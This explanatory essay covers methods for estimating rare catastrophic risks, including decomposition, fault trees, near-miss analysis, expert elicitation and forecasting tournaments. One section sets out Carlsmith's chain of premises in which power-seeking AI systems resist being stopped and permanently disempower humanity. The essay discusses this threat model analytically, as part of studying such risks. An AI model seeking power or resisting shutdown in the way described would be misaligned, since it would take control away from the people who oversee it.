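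In at least one case the correction is small anyway. Some physicists have considered whether empty space could suddenly change into a different state and destroy everything nearby. In 2005 Tegmark and Bostrom estimated how rare such events must be without relying on the Earth's survival. They reasoned that if the events were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed about nine billion years after the Big Bang. They concluded with 95 per cent confidence that the average interval between events was at least 2.5 billion years. The uncorrected method, which Thomas prefers, gives about 4.5 billion.

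*A Pin and a Balloon* accepts that the shadow is real and estimates that it usually shortens the Earth's expected habitable future by a factor of 10 to 100, which still leaves millions of years. More worryingly, it suggests that a natural catastrophe may be long overdue and that a small human push could set it off, as a pin bursts an overfilled balloon. Its main example is runaway global warming. This would make the natural record relevant to human-made risks, but if Thomas is right that the shadow isn't real, the main reason to think a catastrophe is overdue no longer holds.

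## How can a risk be judged when there is no relevant precedent?

The past is a better guide to some unprecedented events than to others. An event may be unprecedented only in its size, like a pandemic deadlier than the Black Death. Planners can then extrapolate from smaller events, though with margins of error as wide as those for solar storms. An event may also combine familiar things in a new way. No international crisis has yet led to a nuclear war, but there have been many crises, and some led to other wars. Or an event may depend on a mechanism that nobody has seen at work, such as AI systems taking power from the people who built them.

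In an essay for the forecasting website Metaculus, Robert de Neufville, a forecaster with a strong record in tournaments, suggests two ways to judge the risk of an event without precedent. The first is to follow a chain of events forward, as a pedestrian does when she sees a car coming and knows, without accident statistics, that it may hit her. The second is to compare the event with the most similar routine events. He counts wars, famines and pandemics as routine because they have happened often enough for people to know roughly how often to expect them. A nuclear war, for example, would differ from a conventional one but would probably escalate in similar ways. Both methods are limited, because the range of possible outcomes grows with every step in the chain, and comparisons are less useful when the events are less alike. De Neufville concludes that any realistic forecast of this kind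 should be highly uncertain.

### Breaking an event into steps

Forecasters can put a number on a chain of events by estimating the probability of each step and multiplying:

probability of A, B and C = P(A) × P(B if A happens) × P(C if A and B happen)

Every probability after the first is conditional, meaning it assumes the earlier steps have happened. This method, called decomposition, is useful when some steps have precedents but the whole chain has none.

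In 2008, Martin Hellman, an engineer at Stanford University, estimated the risk that another crisis over Cuba would end in nuclear war. His *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis* (2012) explains the calculation to students.

| Step | Basis | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Something happens that could start a crisis over Cuba | Three such events from 1960 to 2010 | 6% a year |
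| It becomes a crisis | One of the three did | 1 in 3 |
| Someone uses a nuclear weapon | Opinions of people involved in 1962 | 10–50% |
| A full-scale nuclear war follows | Hellman's judgement | 10–50% |

The low figures multiply to 0.02 per cent a year and the high ones to 0.5 per cent. Over a 78-year lifetime, the chance of nuclear war is therefore between about 1.5 and 32 per cent. Hellman regards this result as a minimum because nuclear war could also start over something other than Cuba.

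Together, the first two rows show only that there was one Cuban crisis in 50 years. Hellman chose the three events himself, and two of them, a threatened blockade in the 1980s and an American missile defence system in Eastern Europe, led to no crisis. If he had found ten such events, the first figure would have been 20 per cent a year and the second 1 in 10, but the product would still have been 2 per cent. By Love's formula, a single event in 50 years is compatible with any rate from zero to 8 per cent a year.

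The other two rows are not based on frequencies. Kennedy's estimate for 1962, up to even odds of war, supports the top of the range, but his adviser Bundy put the odds at about 1 per cent. Hellman set Bundy's figure aside because Kennedy's advisers did not know that Soviet submarines near Cuba carried nuclear torpedoes, and gave little thought to the possibility that Soviet troops on the island had battlefield nuclear weapons. This is a good reason to think Bundy was too optimistic. But if Hellman had kept 1 per cent as his low figure, the bottom of his final range would have been ten times lower, at 0.002 per cent a year. He also wrote that he chose the range for the last step to avoid seeming alarmist, and Beard and colleagues criticise him for picking his evidence on that basis.

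They also warn that multiplying all the low figures together, and then all the high ones, exaggerates the uncertainty, since the probabilities are unlikely to all be at their extremes at once. This is true if the errors are independent, but they may not be. For example, if leaders are more reckless than Hellman supposed, his last two probabilities are both too low.

Hellman's later estimates are at the higher end. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* puts the risk of a major nuclear war from all causes at around 1 per cent a year. Hellman (2022) puts the chance that a crisis like the one in 1962 would escalate to full-scale nuclear war at more than 10 per cent, whereas his original figures had implied anything from 1 to 25 per cent.

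### The dispute over laboratory pandemics

The dispute over experiments that make influenza viruses more dangerous is a harder test of decomposition. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, who wanted a moratorium on such work, put the chance of a resulting pandemic at 0.01 to 0.1 per cent a year for each laboratory. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis of the controversy, compares this with the reply of Ron Fouchier, a virologist who does such research, that a pandemic would result less than once in 33 billion years.

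Both started from US records of four infections in 2,044 laboratory-years at laboratories of the relevant safety level, or about 0.2 per cent per laboratory per year. In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, Fouchier then reduced the probabilities to allow for the safeguards at his own laboratory, to which ten people had access.

| Step | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier |
|---|---|---|
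| A worker becomes infected | 0.2% a year | 0.0001% a year |
| The infection spreads to other people | 5–60% | 0.00025–0.003% |
| Both happen | 0.01–0.1% a year | Once in 33 billion years or less |

The final estimates differ by a factor of about 40 million. Different readings of the accident record account for a factor of only about 14. Fouchier noted that none of the recorded infections involved a virus, and he counted people rather than laboratories. The remaining factor of nearly three million comes from his allowances for safeguards and for a virus he thought would spread less easily between people. He based some allowances on the measured effects of vaccines and drugs, but assumed others, including a factor of ten for safety measures whose effect, he acknowledged, nobody had measured.

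Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, called the factor of ten arbitrary. They also argued that Fouchier had counted some protections twice, because many of the workers in the accident record had already received vaccines or prompt treatment. The lack of viral infections in the record was also weaker evidence than he thought. When no events occur in n trials, the upper bound on the rate is about 3 ÷ n, so no infections in 2,044 laboratory-years is compatible with a rate as high as 0.15 per cent a year, close to the 0.2 per cent he had rejected.

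Lipsitch and Inglesby's most important objection is that several of the safeguards would fail together. Treatment and quarantine work only if somebody notices the exposure. Fouchier credited treatment with cutting the risk of infection by a factor of 5 and quarantine with cutting onward spread by a factor of 100, or 500 in all. But if one exposure in ten goes unnoticed, the two together cannot cut the risk by more than a factor of ten, even if both work perfectly. His final figure is therefore not believable, even for a very careful laboratory. Lipsitch and Inglesby's own estimate may be too high for such a laboratory, and they agreed that some allowance should be made for extra precautions.

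A more detailed assessment by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific came out much closer to their side. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) reports that Gryphon estimated a 0.002 to 0.1 per cent chance per year that accidents in this kind of research in the United States would cause a global pandemic.

The total risk also depends on the number of laboratories. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* cites a count of 14 laboratories doing related work in 2017, and notes that a low risk at each one becomes much higher when added up over places and years. On Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures, the chance that at least one of 14 laboratories would cause a pandemic within ten years is about 1 to 13 per cent.

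### Fault trees

A chain of steps describes only one route to disaster. Engineers cover several routes by drawing a fault tree, starting from the failure and working backwards through everything that could cause it. If several causes must all occur, they meet at an "and" gate, and the engineer multiplies their probabilities. If any one cause is enough, they meet at an "or" gate, and the engineer adds the probabilities, which is accurate enough when they are small. Beard and colleagues found that researchers had used fault trees to study accidental nuclear war and AI safety, and value the trees partly because they show where a safeguard would cut off a route.

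Multiplying probabilities at an "and" gate assumes that the causes are independent. Suppose a country would launch its missiles by mistake only if its radar and its satellites both falsely reported an attack, and that each has a 1 per cent chance of doing so on a tense day. If the two are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 1 in 10,000. Suppose there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance of a software fault that makes both report a false attack. The chance that both are wrong then rises to about 1 in 900, and nearly all of it comes from the shared fault.

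Bayesian networks deal with this problem by giving each part of the system a table of probabilities, one for every combination of the things that affect it. Beard and colleagues considered them more rigorous than fault trees, but knew of nobody who had applied one directly to existential risk. An event with five possible causes, each present or absent, needs a table of 32 probabilities, most of which would be guesses without precedents.

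### Near misses

Planners can also use a fault tree to identify past events in which only some of the steps towards a disaster occurred, and study these as well as actual disasters. Hellman's example is the supersonic airliner Concorde, which had no fatal crashes before July 2000. Then a tyre burst on debris and ruptured a fuel tank, the fuel caught fire, and the aircraft crashed. Concorde's tyres had been failing at least ten times as often as those of other airliners, and more than 10 per cent of the failures had punctured a fuel tank. Anyone who had traced these steps before the crash could have seen that the lack of fatal crashes was misleading.

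Gordon Woo, who models catastrophes for insurers, proposes analysing near misses by asking what change would have pushed the situation towards disaster and how likely that change was (*Counterfactual Disaster Risk Analysis*, 2017). If nobody can name a plausible change, the event was hardly a near miss. In December 1994, for example, French commandos stormed a hijacked airliner after an informant revealed that the hijackers planned to crash it into the Eiffel Tower. Woo estimates that there was at least a 10 per cent chance that the informant would have failed. Because the tower was unharmed, aviation authorities did not revise their policy on hijackings. Woo thinks that if it had been hit, they might have protected cockpits years before the attacks of September 2001.

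Counting near misses can change a risk estimate a good deal. Before 1995, the volcano on the Caribbean island of Montserrat had not erupted since 1630, which suggests a rate of about 0.3 per cent a year. But it had shown serious unrest in the 1890s, 1930s and 1960s. Woo multiplies the frequency of unrest by the chance that unrest leads to an eruption, and gets about 1 per cent a year. With three episodes in a century, this implies that about one in three would lead to an eruption. The volcano erupted in 1995 and destroyed the island's capital two years later.

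Beard and colleagues give the example of asteroids. If asteroids of a certain size strike the Earth at a rate of 0.004 a year, there is a 67 per cent chance that a century of records will contain no strike. Astronomers could also count the asteroids that pass within ten Earth radii of the planet's centre. A circle of that radius has a hundred times the area of the Earth's disc, so about 40 asteroids should pass through it in a century, ignoring the pull of gravity. Dividing the count by 100 estimates the number of strikes per century.

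Asteroid risk is easier to estimate from near misses because we can calculate from geometry how many to expect for each strike. Nobody knows that number for nuclear war, and counting more near misses does not reveal it. Suppose there were 20 serious nuclear near misses in 80 years, none of which led to war. Laplace's rule gives a 1 in 22 chance that the next one will. With one near miss every four years, the risk is 1/4 × 1/22, or about 1.1 per cent a year. Counting only the 80 years without nuclear war gave almost the same answer, 1.2 per cent. Counting more near misses raises their estimated frequency but lowers the estimated chance that each one leads to war, and the two effects nearly cancel out.

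The extra information comes from how close each near miss came to disaster, which is a matter of judgement. Hellman compares the years since 1955 to tosses of a coin that has always landed on tails but in 1962 teetered on its edge. His estimates of how close the near misses came are rough. The captain of one Soviet submarine reportedly ordered his crew to arm a nuclear torpedo before another officer talked him out of it. Hellman thinks it reasonable to put the chance that they would have used it at around 25 per cent, since one of the two officers wanted to. In 1999, a British general in Kosovo refused an American superior's order that might have led to combat with Russian troops. Hellman suggests 50 per cent as a first estimate of the chance that the general would have agreed, because one of the two men favoured the action. Each estimate rests on a sample of two officers, which is too small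 to support much.

Both incidents may also show that safeguards work, since the submarine had more than one officer on board and the British general felt able to disobey. Or the world may have been lucky in who happened to be there. To decide, an investigator can ask whether anyone designed the barrier that held, whether it still exists, and whether there were other barriers behind it. An incident may support both explanations. In January 2015 a winter storm cut a nuclear power plant in Massachusetts off from its outside power lines. The reactor shut down automatically, as designed, but Woo reports that investigators then found a failure to open a valve that supplied cooling water.

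Woo is more worried about complacency, because people who come through an event unharmed tend to move on. *Downward counterfactual analysis of multi-risk cascades* recommends imagining how a past event could have gone worse, and argues that this can speed up decisions officials would otherwise put off. It can also correct unfair blame. In 1976, officials evacuated part of Guadeloupe because of a volcano, but the major eruption they feared never came, and critics long called the evacuation unnecessary. Woo describes a later analysis which concluded that the danger had justified it. But someone who looks only for worse outcomes will find them almost everywhere, so how likely each outcome was matters as much as how it could have happened.

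Secrecy also makes the public record of nuclear close calls biased and incomplete, according to the political scientist Andrew Bennett. He warns that case studies cannot give precise estimates of past risks, but thinks a fuller list of close calls could at least help set a lower limit for those risks.

### Carlsmith's chain of premises

When nobody has seen the mechanism at work, a forecaster may have no frequencies or near misses to use, and so have to base the probabilities on arguments. Carlsmith (2021) made the best-known estimate of this kind in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for Open Philanthropy. His main worry is that AI systems that plan well and have goals their makers did not intend might try to gain power and resist being stopped, because power is useful for almost any goal. He divided the argument into six premises about the period up to 2070 and gave each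 a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, make plans, and understand how to gain and keep power | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% |
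| Some systems in use seek power in ways that do great harm, such as over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| The loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5 per cent. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent. He calls the original number highly unstable and says his main aim was to lay out the argument so that people could debate it.

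Setting out the premises makes disagreement easier to locate. Someone who now considers the first two premises certain can multiply the other four and get about 10 per cent. Small changes to the probabilities also compound. Raising each by ten percentage points, capped at 100, gives about 13 per cent, and lowering each by ten gives 1.6 per cent. No one can judge such premises to within ten points, so the calculation alone can't distinguish a risk of 2 per cent from one of 13.

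A common objection is that long chains push the answer too low. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. People are reluctant to give any step a probability near 100 per cent, so each additional step reduces the product. Ten steps at 80 per cent each come to 11 per cent. An author who wanted a small number could get one by dividing the argument more finely. A chain also leaves out other routes to the same outcome, and Carlsmith says his argument covers only one way AI could cause an existential catastrophe.

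A related problem is that the steps may depend on each other in ways that are easy to miss. Suppose that controlling advanced AI is either hard or easy, with equal probability, and that disaster requires three steps to go wrong. Each has a 90 per cent chance of going wrong if control is hard and a 10 per cent chance if it is easy. Someone who considers each step separately will estimate 50 per cent every time and multiply to get 12.5 per cent. The right answer is the average of 0.9³ and 0.1³, or about 36 per cent. If the first step goes wrong, control is probably hard, so the next step is more likely to go wrong too.

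Carlsmith's premises are conditional, which is the correct approach, but judging them takes some imagination. For the fifth premise, a reader has to picture a world in which AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage and nobody has solved the problem, and then estimate what happens next. A reader who pictures today's world instead will probably give too low a probability. On the other hand, such damage might frighten governments into acting, which would make the later steps less likely. Carlsmith added an appendix on the pitfalls of arguments with many steps.

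The bias can also go the other way. People who list many separate routes to a disaster and add up the probabilities may slightly overestimate each one and end up with too high a total. A forecaster can check for both errors by also estimating the probability of the final outcome directly and finding out why the two estimates differ.

### The chance that the model is wrong

Before the first atomic test, physicists correctly concluded that the atmosphere would not ignite, though de Neufville notes that they did not rule out a more complex kind of burning. In 1954 the designers of a new hydrogen bomb assumed that only one of the two forms of lithium in it would contribute to the explosion. The other form also contributed, so the bomb was 2.5 times as powerful as they expected, and fallout reached people living in the Marshall Islands.

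Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg argued in *Probing the Improbable* (2010) that any estimate of a very small risk should allow for mistakes of this kind. A calculation gives the probability of disaster if its reasoning is sound. The probability a planner needs is

P(disaster) = P(sound) × P(disaster if sound) + P(flawed) × P(disaster if flawed)

Fouchier's estimate shows how much the second term can matter. His higher figure is 3 in 100 billion a year, while the lowest of Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures is 0.01 per cent a year. If there is only a 1 in 1,000 chance that his reasoning contains a serious flaw, and the risk in that case is their 0.01 per cent, the second term is 0.001 × 0.0001, or 1 in 10 million a year. This is more than 3,000 times his own figure, so almost all the risk comes from the possibility that he is wrong. A more precise version of his calculation would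 not change this, but a second, independent argument for the same conclusion would help, because both arguments would have to be flawed.

Larger estimates are much less sensitive to the chance that the argument behind them is flawed. If there is a 10 per cent chance that Carlsmith's argument is badly flawed, and the true risk in that case could be anything from zero to 20 per cent, his 5 per cent estimate shifts to between 4.5 and 6.5 per cent.

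Using the formula requires an estimate of the risk if the argument fails. For many imagined disasters that risk would still be tiny, so the formula does not make every remote danger a serious one. This estimate, like the chance of a flaw, is usually a guess. The formula is most useful as a warning against being reassured by a single calculation.

### How the methods compare

Beard and colleagues reviewed 67 claims covering 13 kinds of hazard and judged the methods behind them on four criteria. They asked how well each method uses the limited evidence (rigour), how well it handles uncertainty, whether a small research group could use it (accessibility), and whether its results help people set priorities and choose policies (utility).

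| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purely analytical arguments | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
| Extrapolation and simple models | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian networks | High to medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Adapting large scientific models | High | High | Very low | High |
| One person's opinion | Low to medium | Very low | High | Low |
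| Opinion surveys | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Giving some experts more weight | Low to medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Structured expert elicitation | High to medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

The main analytical argument is the doomsday argument, which treats the present as a random moment in human history. On one version, there is only a 2.5 per cent chance that we live in the last fortieth of that history. If humanity is 200,000 years old, it therefore has a 97.5 per cent chance of lasting at least another 5,100 years. Another version gives a 20 per cent chance that humanity will not survive the next century. Beard and colleagues think such arguments can at most supply a starting probability for Bayes' rule.

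About 45 per cent of the sources relied at least partly on opinion, including every source on AI. Simple surveys of opinion can give inconsistent results. Suppose three experts estimate the probability of each of two steps towards a disaster. The first gives 90 and 10 per cent, the second 10 and 90, and the third 50 and 50. The median for each step is 50 per cent, and multiplying the two medians gives a 25 per cent chance of disaster. But multiplying each expert's own two estimates gives 9, 9 and 25 per cent, with a median of 9 per cent.

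Beard and colleagues found no method that was best overall, but they wanted researchers to use structured expert elicitation more. In the Delphi technique, for example, experts answer separately, read an anonymous summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and then revise their answers over one or more rounds. In the IDEA protocol, experts argue with each other directly without being pushed to agree, then submit their final estimates anonymously.

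The way experts are questioned can affect their answers. When the biosecurity researcher David Manheim asked infectious disease experts about a natural disease that kills a billion people, many disputed that it could ever happen. He asked for a fundamental reason why it was impossible, then had them describe what such a disease would have to be like. Only one still called it impossible, and that expert now gave a reason, which was that public health measures would always stop it in time. The others reached a reasonable degree of agreement, though none wanted to be quoted.

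Structured elicitation has its own weaknesses. The organisers may choose experts who share a bias, some participants go along with the group to avoid trouble, and discussion can drive opposing camps further apart. The ratings in the table are informal judgements. Beard and colleagues did not test whether the methods they preferred had produced more accurate probabilities, and nobody could test this for existential risks.

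In a 2020 reply, Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, pointed out that the methods easiest to use tend to give the poorest results. He also argued that decision-makers only sometimes need a probability, and that analysts should put their effort into estimates that could change a decision.

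## How accurate are forecasts of rare, distant and unprecedented events?

Nobody can yet check a forecast of human extinction, but researchers can check how accurate the same forecasters were on shorter-term questions and score old forecasts whose dates have passed. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 is especially useful because its participants made forecasts for both the next few years and the year 2100.

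### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament from June to October 2022. Some of the 169 participants were experts on a relevant subject, such as nuclear weapons or AI. The others were superforecasters, who had proved their accuracy in earlier tournaments, mostly on questions that resolved within a year or two. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the four-stage process rewarded participants for accurate forecasts and for arguments that improved other people's forecasts. Participants began by forecasting alone and later argued in teams that mixed experts and superforecasters.

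The organisers could not reward accuracy on questions about 2100, so they tried bonuses for participants who wrote persuasive arguments and accurately predicted the other participants' forecasts. Skill at predicting others' forecasts, called intersubjective accuracy, seems to correlate with accuracy on short-range questions. But if a whole group shares a mistake, someone can predict the group's forecasts accurately and still be wrong about the event.

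The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the median forecasts for 2100. A catastrophe here means the death of more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years.

| Group | Catastrophe by 2100 | Human extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Domain experts | 20% | 6% |
| Superforecasters | 9% | 1% |

The two groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. People who gave high probabilities for one danger tended to give high probabilities for the others, which suggests that their forecasts reflected a general outlook as well as knowledge of each danger. Those who best predicted other people's forecasts gave lower probabilities for every danger.

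Forecasters disagree even about which risks are greater. The median superforecaster thought nuclear war was about seven times as likely as an engineered pathogen to cause extinction by 2100 (0.074 against 0.01 per cent). Ord had guessed that engineered pathogens were about 30 times as likely as nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe, a broader category than extinction. A planner dividing a budget between the two risks would set opposite priorities depending on which estimates they used.

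The medians also depend on who took part. About 42 per cent of the experts and 9 per cent of the superforecasters had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members work on existential risk. Half of the experts and a fifth of the superforecasters dropped out before the end.

### Why few people changed their minds

Participants had four months and a financial incentive to persuade each other, but hardly anyone changed their forecasts. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely on distant questions because nobody would soon prove them wrong. They note in support that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run. These participants also overestimated how worried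 the others were.

This evidence of bias is weaker than it looks, because two people can reason carefully and still make similar short-range forecasts and very different long-range ones. For example, they might agree about how fast AI will improve over the next three years but disagree about whether anyone could control a system much more capable than humans. The overestimation of other people's worry is harder to explain this way, so it is better evidence of bias.

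The format didn't help either. In a later comment on the announcement, one participant described spending about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast and then waiting, usually for more than a week, for replies from mostly anonymous teammates. Another wanted to set up calls, because written comments seemed a poor way to examine such complicated disagreements.

The institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the worried participants put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent, about 170 times the sceptics' estimate of 0.12 per cent.

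### How the short-range forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. They covered AI, climate technology, and nuclear and biological weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) reports that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and that both did far better than educated members of the public.

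Individual participants still failed to beat two very simple rules, which were to predict no change and to extend the current trend. Both rules had an advantage because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't occur or things that change slowly. The median of all the forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. It may have been slightly more accurate than predicting no change, but it did not beat extending the trend.

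These results are a good reason to start from the recent record when forecasting something that changes slowly. They are much weaker evidence about how to forecast catastrophes, because a rule that always predicts no change will score well in every year except the one in which a catastrophe happens.

AI progress was the largest surprise. The table shows the probabilities that each group had given to what actually happened.

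| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, which has exam questions on many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

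Bayes' rule gives a rough idea of how much this should raise our trust in the experts' view of AI. If the four results were independent, we could multiply the probabilities in each column, and the outcomes would be about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. But all four probably had the same cause, the rapid improvement of language models. If we count them as a single observation, the ratio falls to about 3. The results are evidence about the speed of AI progress, but they don't show which group is right about the danger.

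Forecasters made the opposite mistake about climate technology, overestimating its progress. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. Superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

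A planner who had decided in 2022 to discount all expert optimism about new technology would have been right about hydrogen and badly wrong about AI. The difference may be that hydrogen and carbon capture need large plants that take years to finance and build, while developers can improve software much faster. If so, planners should ask what limits how fast a technology can develop before deciding how closely its future will resemble its past.

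### Why old long-range forecasts are hard to score

The tournament's resolved questions covered only about three years. Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, searched for evidence about forecasts made at least ten years ahead. He learned little from it, for reasons he explains in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*

Many old forecasts are too vague to judge. In 1964, for example, forecasters expected "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988 but did not define "reliable". Others are precise, but nobody collected the statistics needed to check them. Forecasters also rarely gave probabilities, and words are a poor substitute. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, the Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy that the plan had a "fair chance" of success. The man who wrote those words later said he had meant three to one against.

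Even a high success rate may mean only that the questions were easy, so forecasts need to be compared with those of a simple rule, and Muehlhauser seldom found such a comparison. He also found little sign that the forecasters had expected anyone to check their work, and few studies that could show which methods had improved forecasts. It was also unclear how well results from old forecasting exercises would apply to the forecasts he and his colleagues make about grants.

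He commissioned a new study of more than 400 old forecasts, but it treated every forecast as a prediction of when something would first happen. One forecast from 1975 described the antennas that three deep-space stations would have in 1985. The study counted it as 13 years off because the stations already had those antennas in 1972.

Muehlhauser also examined the popular claim that expert forecasts are no better than chance after five years. The claim goes back to a large study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Accuracy fell in that study, but by less than Muehlhauser had expected. The experts' score for telling likely events from unlikely ones dropped from 0.027 on forecasts one or two years ahead to 0.021 on forecasts mostly three to five years ahead.

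### A test over 25 years

Tetlock had also asked some of his participants, in 1988 and 1997, about events up to 25 years away, so nobody could score all the answers until 2022. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, compared specialists' forecasts with those of well-educated generalists on which countries would openly become nuclear powers and which borders would change or regions secede.

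Specialists on nuclear proliferation did well, with an average Brier score of 0.05 on their 25-year forecasts (lower is better). Someone who knew in advance that about 12 per cent of the questions would end with a new nuclear power, and answered "12 per cent" every time, would have scored about 0.11. When the specialists gave a probability above 50 per cent, they were wrong 23 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent for the generalists, so they were not simply giving every country a high probability.

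*Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), a reply by Tetlock and colleagues to commentators on the study, gives the average forecasts for individual countries.

| Country | Specialists' 25-year forecast | Generalists' 25-year forecast | Became a declared nuclear power? |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 75% | 54% | Yes |
| North Korea | 72% | 52% | Yes |
| Pakistan | 71% | 51% | Yes |
| Iran | 52% | 46% | No |
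| Iraq | 37% | 49% | No |
| Saudi Arabia | 6% | 14% | No |
| Japan | 5% | 10% | No |

The specialists on borders had no such advantage. Everyone found the border questions harder, and errors grew about two and a half times as fast as forecasts reached further ahead. The political scientist Daniel Treisman, one of the commentators, suggested that expertise helps when an outcome has regular causes that aren't obvious. A country needs certain materials, technology and motives to build a bomb, so a specialist knows what to look for, whereas borders change for many local reasons.

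Treisman's idea could help planners decide which forecasts to trust. The question of which countries will be able to make a particular pathogen in ten years resembles the question about nuclear powers, because it depends on known technical steps. The question of whether a border clash will escalate into nuclear war is probably of the other kind. Nobody has yet established what the regular causes of an AI takeover would be.

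Tetlock and colleagues admit that the study is small. It had 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997, who spent about a minute on each country, and only three countries changed status. The researchers picked things that change slowly, to give long-range forecasting a chance. They extended the trend in accuracy and projected that, even a century ahead, proliferation specialists would still do better than always answering "50 per cent". This is a very low standard for rare events, since "50 per cent" scores 0.25 however rare the event is.

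In 1997 the same people had estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat.

| Period from 1997 | Proliferation specialists | Others |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

The specialists' figures are fairly consistent with each other, since an 11 per cent risk in each of four 25-year periods gives a risk of about 37 per cent over a century. The others' 18 per cent would imply about 55 per cent. The specialists also scored better for the first 25 years, because no war occurred. But if someone had used a nuclear weapon before 2007, the specialists would have scored worse than the others.

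A single run of history can't show which group was closer to the true risk. Tetlock and colleagues point out that the annual risk of nuclear use could have been 5 per cent, in which case the world was lucky, or a billion times smaller. Even at 5 per cent a year, the chance of 25 years without nuclear use is about 28 per cent.

### Forecasts of AI progress since 2024

In October 2026 Benjamin Todd, who writes about advanced AI, scored a range of AI forecasts, including his own, against the previous 18 months (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, though not by much. What they expected within six months usually took between six and 18 months.

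Some recent forecasts about AI were too low. In August 2025 Todd forecast that by the end of 2026 AI would solve 32 per cent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, which was more than most forecasters on the same panel expected. AI had solved 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

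The least accurate forecast was about mathematical research. In a survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024, the median respondent expected AI to solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Todd had put the chance of AI solving such a problem by the end of 2027 at 7 per cent.

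Some groups' forecasts were more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 per cent and the result was 40.7. The median was also close on three other tests, but it was 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, which measures hacking skill. Some forecasters can evidently predict AI progress a year ahead, at least on standard tests.

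Todd thinks his early forecasts underestimated AI progress because he expected its pace, which had risen in 2024, to fall partway back to the older trend. Kahneman and Tversky recommended this kind of correction, which moves an estimate towards the average of past cases. It usually helps, but it fails if the rate of change has shifted. In early 2025 nobody had enough data to be sure whether it had.

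Todd and most other forecasters were right that AI would not have large effects on employment or GDP by now. So they were better at predicting AI's early economic effects than its abilities. Existential risk depends on both, so a planner who learns that AI has improved faster than expected can't assume the danger has grown in proportion.

### The expert panel's estimates

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which repeatedly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public. In May and June 2026 it asked them about catastrophes that kill more than 10 per cent of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance that AI would cause one at 0.3 per cent by 2030, 2 per cent by 2050 and 5 per cent by 2100.

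The answers depended heavily on how fast AI improves. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives a median of 2 per cent by 2100 if progress to 2030 is slow and AI remains a capable assistant, and 10 per cent if AI comes to match or surpass the best people at mental and physical work. Experts attributed about 30 per cent of all catastrophic risk to AI in the slow case and about two thirds in the fast one. Since forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress, the panel's overall figure may give too little weight to the fast case.

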